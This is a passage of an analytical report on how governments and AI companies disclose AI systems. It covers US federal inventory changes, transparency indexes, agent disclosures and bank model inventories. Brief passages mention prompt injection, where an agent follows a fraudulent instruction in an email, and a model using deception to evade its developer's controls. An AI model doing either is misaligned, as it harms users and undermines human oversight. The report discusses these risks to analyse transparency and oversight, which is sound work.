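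Canada collects some of this information outside its register, through the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's possible effects on rights, fairness and accountability. Since 2019, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal agencies that deploy automated decision systems to complete this assessment. It places the system at one of four impact levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. An assessment can supply information on risk and human involvement that the register lacks, but it mostly describes a system as the agency planned it before deployment.

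Agencies are supposed to publish these assessments, but readers can rarely find one. Das, Tessono and colleagues saw few signs of completed assessments in the register, and they cite earlier research that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools. Some of those tools may fall outside the directive, so the figure doesn't measure how many agencies broke the rule.

### Australia's statements without a list

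Australia instead had each agency publish a prose statement about its use of AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues looked for statements from 173 agencies in November 2025. They found 101, with a median length of 498 words, and sorted all 2,923 sentences by topic.

Every statement discussed compliance with rules, and 92% mentioned some way of monitoring AI. Fewer addressed effects on the public (74%) or defined what the agency meant by AI (41%). These percentages are generous because one relevant passage was enough for a statement to count.

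The format gives limited information about human oversight. Services Australia, which pays benefits, wrote that it does not use AI to process claims and that "final decisions or actions are made by a human". That commitment is meaningful and would rule out the benefits office's agent. But Pan and colleagues found that such statements generally lack detail on how the oversight works, such as how staff review outputs or how often they overrule them. The statement would be consistent with using either the classifier or the chatbot, even if a clerk approved every output.

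When a statement covers a whole agency, readers cannot tell which system a fact applies to. Information Age reported that the Australian Taxation Office was running or developing 43 AI systems, but the office's statement described only broad roles such as fraud detection and "tax time nudging". It did not show which of the 43 affect a taxpayer's bill or which depend on the same supplier. Many small agencies use a larger department's computer systems and refer to its policies, so a reader may need both bodies' statements to understand one tool.

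Australia already has categories that would work well in a list of systems. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Classification system for AI use* has seven usage patterns and six domains. "Workplace productivity" includes summarising documents, "Workflow automation" includes updating records, and "Decision-making and administrative action" includes adjusting payments. If the benefits office labelled each system individually, the labels would distinguish the agent from the chatbot, which the American classification cannot guarantee. But in an agency-wide statement, the office would list the patterns for its harmless chatbot and its payment-changing agent together.

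## How US federal entries changed between 2023 and 2025

A list that comes out every year should let readers compare a system's entry with the previous one. The United States has published its federal inventory as a single file for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Das and colleagues tried to follow individual systems through all three. The files differ a great deal:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
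| **Entries** | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| **Fields** | 10 | 62 | 36 |
| **ID column** | Yes | No | Yes, but empty for 704 entries |
| **Label for the riskiest uses** | None | "Rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both | "High-impact" |

Even a single year's inventory can change after it is published. According to FedScoop, several agencies struggled to meet the deadline for the 2024 list, which grew from about 1,700 uses when the Biden administration first published it to 2,133 in a later version.

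### Matching entries without a lasting ID

The federal files have no persistent identifier that would connect the old and new entries if the benefits office renamed its chatbot "Claims Assistant". The IDs for 2023 and 2025 are in different formats, and Das and colleagues got no matches from them.

They first matched entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical titles, which gave 1,162 matches between 2024 and 2025. A program then scored the remaining pairs within each agency from 0 to 1 and proposed at most one match for each entry. Titles made up 72% of the score's weight, descriptions 20% and bureaus 8%. The first author checked the 186 most plausible proposals and accepted 170.

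The author could not have decided these cases from the scores alone. The author accepted the match between "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, but rejected the one between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

The researchers found 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, covering about 62% of the 2024 entries. Only 254 of the 2023 entries had a match in 2024, and the researchers could follow 150 uses through all three years. One person judged the doubtful pairs, but these make up only an eighth of the 2024–2025 matches, so a few mistakes would change little. The bigger limitation is that the method works best for systems that keep their names.

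An entry without a match might describe a new system, or an old one that an agency has renamed, merged with another or split in two. For example, FedScoop reports that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. The lists don't show whether the FBI stopped using it or stopped reporting it.

### Questions that came and went

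Das and colleagues describe three ways in which the public account of a system can change while the system stays the same. OMB can rewrite the questions, and an agency can move the system into a category with fewer required answers or replace an old answer with a new one or a blank. They compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript page that someone has scraped and written over.

The 2023 federal inventory listed little beyond each use case's name, office, summary, stage of development and a description of the technique. FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies' AI use case disclosures* (2023) noted that the inventory left out suppliers, even though some agencies had named them in their own lists. OMB added dozens of questions in 2024 and removed many of them in 2025.

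Some of the cuts were sensible. The 2024 form had questions about how long a team had waited for developer tools and whether it could request computing power. An outsider can learn little about risk from the answers, and the Justice Department left the four main questions of this kind blank in all 189 of its entries.

Other cuts removed information that a risk assessor would want. OMB dropped the questions on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, how the agency told people about the AI, whether they could opt out, and what the agency had done about uneven performance across demographic groups. It also dropped a question about documentation, so nobody can use the 2025 file to check whether documentation has improved since 2024, when agencies reported complete documentation for 17.2% of entries, limited documentation for 31.9% and none for 16.3%.

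OMB also added questions, including whether operators of high-impact systems have had training and whether those systems have a fail-safe. It moved common commercial tools into a separate file and replaced free-text descriptions of techniques with a fixed list.

New wording can also look like a change in the systems. Among 425 matched uses that reported who developed them in both years, the share with some in-house development rose from 60.0% to 77.4%. Much of the increase probably comes from the new answer options, because a system's origins rarely change in a year, although agency staff may have joined some projects that were still under way.

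### How a system leaves the top category

Agencies have to answer the form's nine extra questions about safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses, and they decide for themselves which uses are high-impact.

Das and colleagues found 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. A year later, agencies classed 228 of them (83.8%) as high-impact. The other 44 were no longer in the top category.

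Sixteen of those 44 went into a middle category, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", for uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not. The agency must explain why in writing. The remaining 28 went straight to "not high-impact", which requires no explanation. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28, including all of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). This rule is backwards, because an agency has to explain less when it makes the larger change.

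Most classifications were stable, however. In a separate analysis, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name and found that 85% of those in the top category in 2024 stayed there. Agencies downgraded 32 and upgraded eight.

The two analyses disagree about how much the definition changed. Brookings describes the 2024 rule as covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and the 2025 rule as covering only AI that is "the principal basis" for them. On that account, some downgrades apply a narrower rule, and agencies gave this reason for more than half of the 32. Das and colleagues report that the 2024 definition already included the "principal basis" test. If so, most of the downgrades reflect agencies reassessing their own systems. The high share of unchanged labels fits a small change in the rule better than a large one, but only specific reasons for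 each system could settle how much the rule change mattered.

Agencies seldom gave specific reasons. The middle category had 110 entries in 2025, and the 109 written justifications contained only 69 different texts. All 32 of the Justice Department's entries in this category had the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition and adds that the AI doesn't meet it. (These are not the 32 downgrades that Brookings counted.)

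One of them was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching records about people. The department described the tool's output identically in both years but moved the tool out of the rights-impacting category. It had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025.

The shared sentence may well be true of all 32 systems. If investigators treat Accurint's results as one lead among many, the results aren't the principal basis for anything. The department could have shown this by describing what investigators do with a result. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) came closer for one tool, writing that staff could use its results only as investigative leads and never to determine an enforcement action. Several Department of Energy entries stated only that the impact "has not been determined", which is a reason to postpone the decision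 rather than decide that the impact is low.

Officials can also disagree about whether a system is high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports on a Small Business Administration pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. The agency's inspector general believes the system is high-impact, but managers said it was not, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. A flag may determine which borrowers are investigated, even though it doesn't itself punish them, and the term "principal basis" is too vague to settle whether that counts.

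According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which requires more scrutiny. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had classed its own résumé-screening tool as high-impact.

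### PATTERN in two offices

The Justice Department's PATTERN system scores prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend. The department listed it twice in 2024 and classed both entries as rights-impacting. PATTERN again had two entries in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs, the department's grants and research arm, classed its entry as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not class its own that way.

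The Bureau of Prisons holds the prisoners, so its use of the score would normally affect them more directly than the other office's use. The different labels could still be defensible, because a label applies to a use rather than a system, and two offices could use the same score for purposes that matter to different degrees. Someone who found only the Bureau's entry would conclude that the score has no major effect on anyone, and would find no required answers about testing or appeals.

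VA did something similar with two lines of ultrasound equipment, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95. In 2024 it classed both as rights-impacting and safety-impacting. In 2025 it reported the same output for both but classed only Vivid iq as high-impact. Neither entry includes a reason.

### Missing answers about safeguards

Agencies often failed to answer the extra questions even when those questions applied. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about reducing risk.

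Das and colleagues found that agencies had left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9%, which implies a total of about 227 such uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the blanks. Excluding those 94 entries, eight of the remaining 133 or so were blank, about 6%.

But VA's 94 uses can't explain all of Brookings' figure, because they are only about 41% of the total. If both analyses covered the same entries, roughly three quarters of the other uses also lacked at least one required answer. Most agencies had therefore described possible harms but left out something else, and training was a common weak point. Agencies reported established operator training in only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. The Justice Department described training as in progress for all its entries, and VA left the question blank throughout.

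The timing makes these gaps more understandable. Agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026 but had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place, so some were probably still working on them. But people were already subject to these systems, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

Completed answers were not always informative either. Asked about the potential impacts of its résumé-screening tool, ICE answered that it would identify them during its impact assessment, although the tool was already deployed. DHS was more candid about a model that assesses passengers. Its entry lists false positives, false negatives and bias against certain types of traveller among the risks, but omits who reviews a flagged passenger and how anyone would notice a missed threat.

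Agency inventories were already incomplete in fiscal year 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, covered about 1,200 current and planned uses that agencies had reported for that year, and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. Some lacked required items such as the stage of development, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO counted whole inventories with any such problem, whereas Brookings counted individual high-impact uses, so the two figures can't show whether reporting has improved. GAO later told a congressional subcommittee that VA had still not acted on GAO's recommendation to update its inventory.

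### Two departments behind most of the changes

To find out whether agencies were giving fuller answers, Das and colleagues compared matched uses for which the rules required an answer in both 2024 and 2025. They counted a change from a blank to an answer as a gain, and a change from an answer to a blank as a loss.

| Question | Uses compared | Gained an answer | Lost an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
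| How the agency developed or bought the AI | 548 | 116 | 5 |
| What data the AI relies on | 548 | 140 | 46 |
| Whether it has security authorisation | 548 | 110 | 89 |
| Whether it involves personal information | 485 | 102 | 90 |
| Whether it includes custom code | 485 | 110 | 3 |

Gains outnumbered losses on every question in the table. Among all entries that had to answer, the share of blank answers about development fell from about 20% to under 3%, and the share about demographic variables fell from 57.6% to 34.5%.

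Almost all the changes on two questions, security authorisation and personal information, came from two departments. The Justice Department accounted for 105 of the 110 entries that gained an answer on security authorisation and 100 of the 102 that gained one on personal information. Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 of the 89 entries that lost an answer on authorisation and 76 of the 90 that lost one on personal information. The most likely explanation is that each department changed how it filled in the form, since dozens of unrelated systems would not all change in the same way at once.

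VA's entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score gave less information in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, VA listed the patient data the tool relied on, including laboratory results and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as model variables, and reported that the tool did not involve personal information. In 2025, it left all three questions blank. Nothing in the new entry indicates that the tool had changed, so the 2024 entry is the better description of it.

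Fewer agencies left the question about demographic variables blank, but many answered with only a general assurance that they complied with the law. The number of entries that named the demographic variables in a model fell from 65 to 36, even though the inventory had grown.

The answers on security authorisation are especially hard to interpret. The Department of the Interior went from mostly "yes" (75.4%) to mostly "no" (88.4%), and reversed its answer for 52 matched uses. It might have withdrawn approvals or might equally have read the question differently. An approval often covers a larger computer system that contains the AI, so two officials could reasonably give different answers about the same tool.

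Das and colleagues also report that only about 46% of the entries that had to answer this question did so in each year. But their figures for matched uses imply that about 80% answered in 2024 and 84% in 2025. Both can be right only if entries without a match answered far less often. Comparing matched uses gives safer evidence of change because it follows the same systems.

The evidence is thinnest on the questions that matter most for risk, which cover impact assessments, independent reviews, monitoring and appeals. Only 26 matched uses had to answer these questions in both years. For each question, nine of the 26 had an answer in 2023 but not in 2025, but the group is too small to support conclusions about the whole government.

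### What happened to Hurricane Score

Hurricane Score was an ICE tool that scored people who remained in the community during their immigration cases. Scores ran from one to five, and a higher score meant the person was more likely to abscond. ICE first deployed it in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS acknowledged that an inaccurate score might lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient.

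The department's account of the tool changed in several ways between the two inventories:

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources of error** | False positives and bias | False positives |
| **Country of origin among the demographic variables** | Yes | No |
| **Contesting a result** | An established process | Law precludes an appeal |

The 2025 entry also described the score "as one of many factors" in managing a case. DHS explained none of these changes.

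Some of the changes may come from new wording on the form. In 2024 agencies had to describe a system's "key risks", and in 2025 its "potential impacts". The 2024 question about contesting a result covered any "fallback and escalation process", whereas the 2025 question covered only appeals. An official could truthfully have given different answers about an unchanged tool, since a person might be able to ask for a review without having a legal right of appeal.

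The missing variable is harder to explain this way. ICE may have removed country of origin from the model, which would be a substantial change, and test results from the earlier version might no longer apply. Or it may have removed only the words from the entry, in which case the model would still treat people differently according to where they came from. A risk assessor would need to know which of these happened, but the inventory has no field for recording it. A dated log of changes, with the old answers still visible, would at least show readers that the entry had changed.

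### Updates after the April deadline

VA filled in most of its missing safeguard answers soon after the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the department completed all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved another four out of deployment, which exempted them. The total of 94 matches the number of VA blanks that Das and colleagues had found for potential impacts. Those blanks were still in OMB's combined file when the researchers downloaded it in April, so anyone relying on that version would have outdated information about VA.

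Other agencies reduced their obligations by changing labels. The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and reclassified them as not high-impact. The change may have corrected an overcautious label, but the department did not respond to FedScoop's questions. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its updated inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed an independent review.

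DHS did not publish its update until July. Customs and Border Protection, also part of DHS, moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate tool from deployed back to pilot and also deleted its safeguard answers, although all of them had been "in-progress". OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards only if they are limited in scale and duration, among other conditions.

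In the same update, DHS listed an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The January version had described it as not yet deployed, so a high-impact system had been running for about a year before the public inventory showed it was in use. The new entry names the supplier, the risks and the steps to reduce them. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called it "what a good disclosure looks like".

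DHS also retired Hurricane Score in July. Under OMB's 2025 guidance, an agency must list a retired use in one more inventory and may then leave it out. If OMB keeps that rule, a tool that ICE used for seven years could disappear from the current list after one more release.

As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published guidance for the 2026 inventory, so it is unclear whether the questions will change again. Guidance may already exist, since FedScoop reports that OMB first circulated the 2025 version inside the government without publishing it.

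## What companies disclose about the systems they build and run

An agency can report only what it knows about a system, and if it bought the system, companies have much of the information. Suppose the benefits office bought its agent instead of building it. A developer trained the language model. A seller added software that lets the model read files and change records, and sold the result as a product. The office, as the user, gave the product a login to the payment system and decided that no clerk would approve the changes. One company can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models and also sells agents built on them.

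A risk assessor would need something from each of the three. The developer knows when the model changed, the seller knows which tools come with the product, and only the user knows what the login can reach. If the user is a private company, the records look roughly like this:

| Role | Main records | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | System cards | A model, as tested before release |
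| **Developer** | Safety frameworks | The company's rules for assessing and releasing models |
| **Developer** | Usage reports | Large groups of users |
| **Seller** | Product documentation, security certificates | A product before a customer has set it up |
| **User** | Filings for investors | The company as a whole |
| **User** | Internal inventories | Individual systems, but the public can't see them |

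None of the public records in the table routinely describes a deployment.

### System cards and the Transparency Index

A system card is a report a developer publishes when releasing a model. It usually covers what the model can do, how it performed in tests for dangerous behaviour, and what safeguards the developer added. Despite the name, it mostly describes a model, because the developer runs the tests before customers have connected the model to anything. A card might show how often the model obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a test document, but not that a benefits office lets the model change payments. Later updates can also leave the card out of date.

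*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, is the broadest check on what developers publish. ("Foundation model" is another name for a base model.) It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them, and the companies could then respond.

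The average score was 40.69. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk test results when they released their models, and three published evidence that their safeguards work. Only IBM released enough code and detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing information about their models, such as size and architecture. Wan and colleagues conclude that model cards and technical reports generally lack this essential information. A risk assessor can often manage without it, since knowing that a system runs on a large language model is enough to choose the right kind of test. Missing information about versions is a bigger problem. All 13 companies publish a change log, but six don't disclose how they number and retire versions.

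The fall from an average of 58 in 2024 doesn't show that developers became much more secretive, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine stayed exactly the same. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that didn't submit one. These scored about half as much on average as the reports companies wrote themselves, partly because companies often reveal new facts when they fill in the form.

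Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024 Amazon said it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. A year later, it answered that it does not publicly disclose its versioning protocols for its newer Nova models.

### What developers know about use

Of the 100 indicators, 36 concern what happens once a model is in use, and companies satisfied 17.8 of these on average. The scores vary a lot by topic:

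| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for products and customers | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Policy on how the model should behave | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Impact (who uses the model, and in which products) | 29% |
| Usage data | 25% |

Developers publish much more about the permitted uses of a model than about how customers actually use it. The impact questions cover the five main outside products that use the model, the five main business customers and the five largest government contracts. Good answers would link a model to at least some of its deployments.

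IBM and the business software company Writer scored highest on both of the weakest topics, but both disclose that they lack information from customers about how heavily their models are used and for what. The scoring rules can award a point to a developer that admits it lacks a fact and names the party that has it. This is sensible, since a developer can't publish what it doesn't know, but it means a developer can score high without the public learning how customers use its models.

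### What three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a covered developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that lists the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A system card can serve as this report.

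Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Under the Act, that term covers only risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that got 400 people's benefits wrong overnight would fall far below those thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

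The public will see only part of what companies report. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027.

These laws require developers to publish descriptions of their models and policies, but they don't require a company that buys access to a model and connects it to its payroll system to publish anything. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but, as Wan and colleagues point out, little else.

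### Thirty agents and 240 safety fields

Sellers of agents publish even less about safety than developers do about models. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates, found mainly by asking language models to search for them, and applied three sets of criteria:

- **Agency.** The agent had to work with limited oversight, complete at least three tool calls by itself, be able to change things on a computer, and handle loosely worded tasks. It had to meet all four conditions.
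- **Impact.** One sign of importance was enough, such as 10,000 searches for the product or a developer worth at least $1 billion.
- **Practicality.** The agent had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering, and suitable for general tasks.

The final list had 12 chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. It would not include an agent built only for benefits claims, even if offices used it widely.

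The researchers recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, 1,350 in total. Seven researchers divided the work by topic, so the same person judged a given question for every agent, and at least one other researcher reviewed each answer. They resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations but didn't test how the agents behave. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature doesn't exist. Most government inventories would benefit from making the same distinction.

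They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, about 17%. On the eight questions about safety, evaluation and social impact the figure was 135 of 240, or 56%:

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 | 44% |

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one.

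An empty field doesn't show that a company skipped a safety test, because the company may have tested the agent and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The Index is also nearly a year old, and some of these products have probably changed a lot since.

Companies published results when these helped to sell the product. They published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, but no internal safety test results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23.

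Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.) For the rest, readers who want safety results must rely mostly on documents about the underlying model. These are a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and the software that plans its steps. A model that refuses to help with fraud in a chat window might still follow a fraudulent instruction in an email the agent opens.

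Sellers of business platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing, offers an agent builder called Breeze. The company has security certifications and hired a firm to try to break into the product, but published neither the method nor the results. Even full results would leave out a lot, because HubSpot can't foresee every deployment. Its customers choose what triggers an agent and whether a person must approve its actions, but they can't inspect the model.

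Most of the 30 agents covered by Staufer and colleagues rely on three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The paper says "almost all", but it also reports that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China. This concentration means a fault or price rise in one family could affect many products at once. It also lets evaluators learn about many products by studying a few models. But nine agents let customers choose between models from different suppliers, so a product's name may not reveal which model a customer is running.

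### What companies tell investors

Companies that use AI products publish the least about them. In the United States, a publicly traded company must describe its business and material risks in an annual report, but the form has no item for listing the AI systems it runs.

The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in these reports, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern. The increase is a poor measure of adoption because companies have a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. They can also issue the warning without naming a system. A bank could report that AI errors might harm its reputation whether it used one chatbot for marketing copy or hundreds of agents with access to customers' accounts.

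Surveys give a better estimate of how many companies use AI, but not of what kind of system they run. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies reported that they were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025, but "experimenting" could mean a trial by two employees.

### The inventories banks keep

Banks have kept detailed inventories of their models for years, because a faulty model can lose them a lot of money. Bank supervisors can examine them, but the public can't.

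Guidance that the Federal Reserve issued with another bank regulator in 2011 described what a model inventory should contain. The list included:

- the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on that use
- its inputs, its outputs, and its components, which might include other models
- whether it was working properly, and when somebody last updated it
- who was responsible for developing and validating it
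- the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the model should remain valid

This inventory was better than most government forms because it covered the date of the last update and its entry on components could show that one model depended on another. It didn't cover autonomy or what a model could change, probably because regulators had in mind models that produced estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default, and left the action to people or other software.

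Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes inventories as common industry practice but lists no fields. It states only that an effective inventory gives a bank enough information to understand the risks of its models, individually and together. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

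The new version also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank had the benefits office's three systems, the guidance would probably cover the text classifier but not the chatbot or the agent, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

The regulators had some reason for this, since much of the guidance concerns comparing a model's estimates with what later happened. That method is hard to apply to a chatbot's summary or an agent's choice of steps. Banks may still list these systems, because the guidance tells them to use their own risk management for any tools it doesn't cover. But each bank can decide which facts to record, so a supervisor may find it hard to compare one bank's agents with another's. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes a similar complaint, that bankers must sort out agentic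 AI for themselves.

The gap may be temporary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in its April 2026 notice *Model Risk Management* that regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

A bank can also have trouble getting the facts about a model it buys. The Federal Reserve warns that a supplier may treat a model's code, data or methods as proprietary and not share them. A large bank can at least require disclosure in its contract, but a small agency buying the same product may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

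### Systems that only the developer uses

AI developers also use their own models, sometimes before anyone else can. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of their model releases. Google, for example, may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers, and then offer it to a small share of users. This general description doesn't show which models are running inside Google or what those models can change there.

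The AI Agent Index excludes agents that companies use only internally, and Staufer and colleagues consider systems inside the leading AI companies much more opaque than the ones they studied. Internal agents can still be risky. For example, if an agent can edit the code that trains the next model, its mistakes could affect every product built on that model.

California's law addresses internal use of models in three ways. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must also report some incidents that could happen before release, such as a model using deception to evade the developer's controls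 in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one. The risk-assessment summaries that companies send to the state are exempt from public-records requests. Because these summaries are not lists of deployments, even the officials who read them may not learn how many agents a company runs or which of its systems those agents can alter.

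### How to read a usage report

Some developers partly fill the gap by publishing reports on how people use their models. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area because it has analysed a million consumer conversations and the economic tasks people do with Claude. They also found that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

*A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to read such reports. The reader first works out which of seven questions a claim answers: who uses AI, which system, where, when, what for, why, or how. The reader then decides whether the claim is about actual use, potential use or a forecast, and finally checks what method produced it and whether the people and systems in the sample support it.

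The researchers, several of them at Microsoft, applied the framework to 111 documents, from marketing pages to technical reports, published by six developers, including Microsoft itself. On average, the documents covered potential use more often than actual use (61% against 51%). The gap was wider for questions about what people do with AI, and why and how they do it (80% against 39%). Of the documents, 34% described no method, and only 11 used large-scale analysis of logs of real conversations.

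Readers can easily mistake claims about potential use for facts about actual use. For example, Google reported making NotebookLM, its research assistant, available in more than 200 countries and territories, but that doesn't mean people in all of them use it.

Log analysis is stronger evidence, but developers can still read too much into it. An Anthropic report described startups as the main early adopters of Claude Code, although the data contained no information about company size. The same report generalized about software developers from people who used Claude through Anthropic's own programming interface, even though other companies also provide access to Claude. Another Anthropic report covered only 18 days of students' conversations and acknowledged that their use probably varies over the year.

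Balayn and colleagues also found that several documents discussed deliberate misuse, but none reported on ordinary users causing harm by accident, which is the more likely danger in a benefits office. The wording often hides how autonomous a system is. One OpenAI document describes programmers who "lean on" GPT models to write and debug code, which could mean that the model does the whole job or that a programmer gives it small pieces and checks each one.

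A good usage report can help an assessor decide what to test. For example, if logs showed that many people used a model to interpret medical results, the assessor would have a reason to test it on that task. But the report would summarize thousands of conversations, so it couldn't reveal that one hospital had connected the model to its prescribing system.

### Why companies withhold information

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators in the Transparency Index, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 33 indicators.

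Google gave more specific reasons for some of its 30 omissions. It argued that details about training data could help people poison that data, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets or make its models easier to reverse-engineer. It also said that some effects of its models are hard to measure.

Among the companies that refused to take part, one didn't consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The second reason is odd, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risk when they build on it.

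The researchers also point to incentives that companies seldom mention. Publishing evidence that a model is risky could help people who later sue over harm the model caused, and copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

These reasons justify withholding some facts more than others. A rival might learn something useful from the amount of computing power behind a model, so companies understandably protect that figure. IBM did publish it and scored 95 overall, but IBM puts the full cost of its model at about $10 million, so it may have had less to lose than a company at the frontier. A rival would learn much less from the version number of a model that is already on sale, or from whether a product can send emails without approval.

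Security is a better reason to withhold an agent's exact permissions, but it seldom justifies withholding a general description, as is also true of government inventories. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they withhold other facts, yet both published enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that disclosure.

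## Which model is behind the product name

A product's name rarely reveals which model it runs on. One entry from the Department of Veterans Affairs is a partial exception. It describes a tool that helps cybersecurity staff review possible attacks. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, VA attributes the tool to a company called Andesite AI and adds that Andesite uses "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)". Bedrock is Amazon's service for running other companies' models, and Claude Sonnet is a line of language models from Anthropic. The entry helps to separate four facts that are easy to confuse:

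| Fact | VA's tool | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model class** | Large language model | Choose a suitable kind of test |
| **Base model** | Claude Sonnet | Look up known faults and find other systems that share them |
| **Version** | Not given | Check whether an old test result still applies |
| **Vendor** | Andesite AI | Find out whom to ask for the rest |

The vendor's name is the easiest of these details to collect because it is on the invoice. It is also the least informative about risk because one vendor can sell products built on many models.

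### Why the class matters

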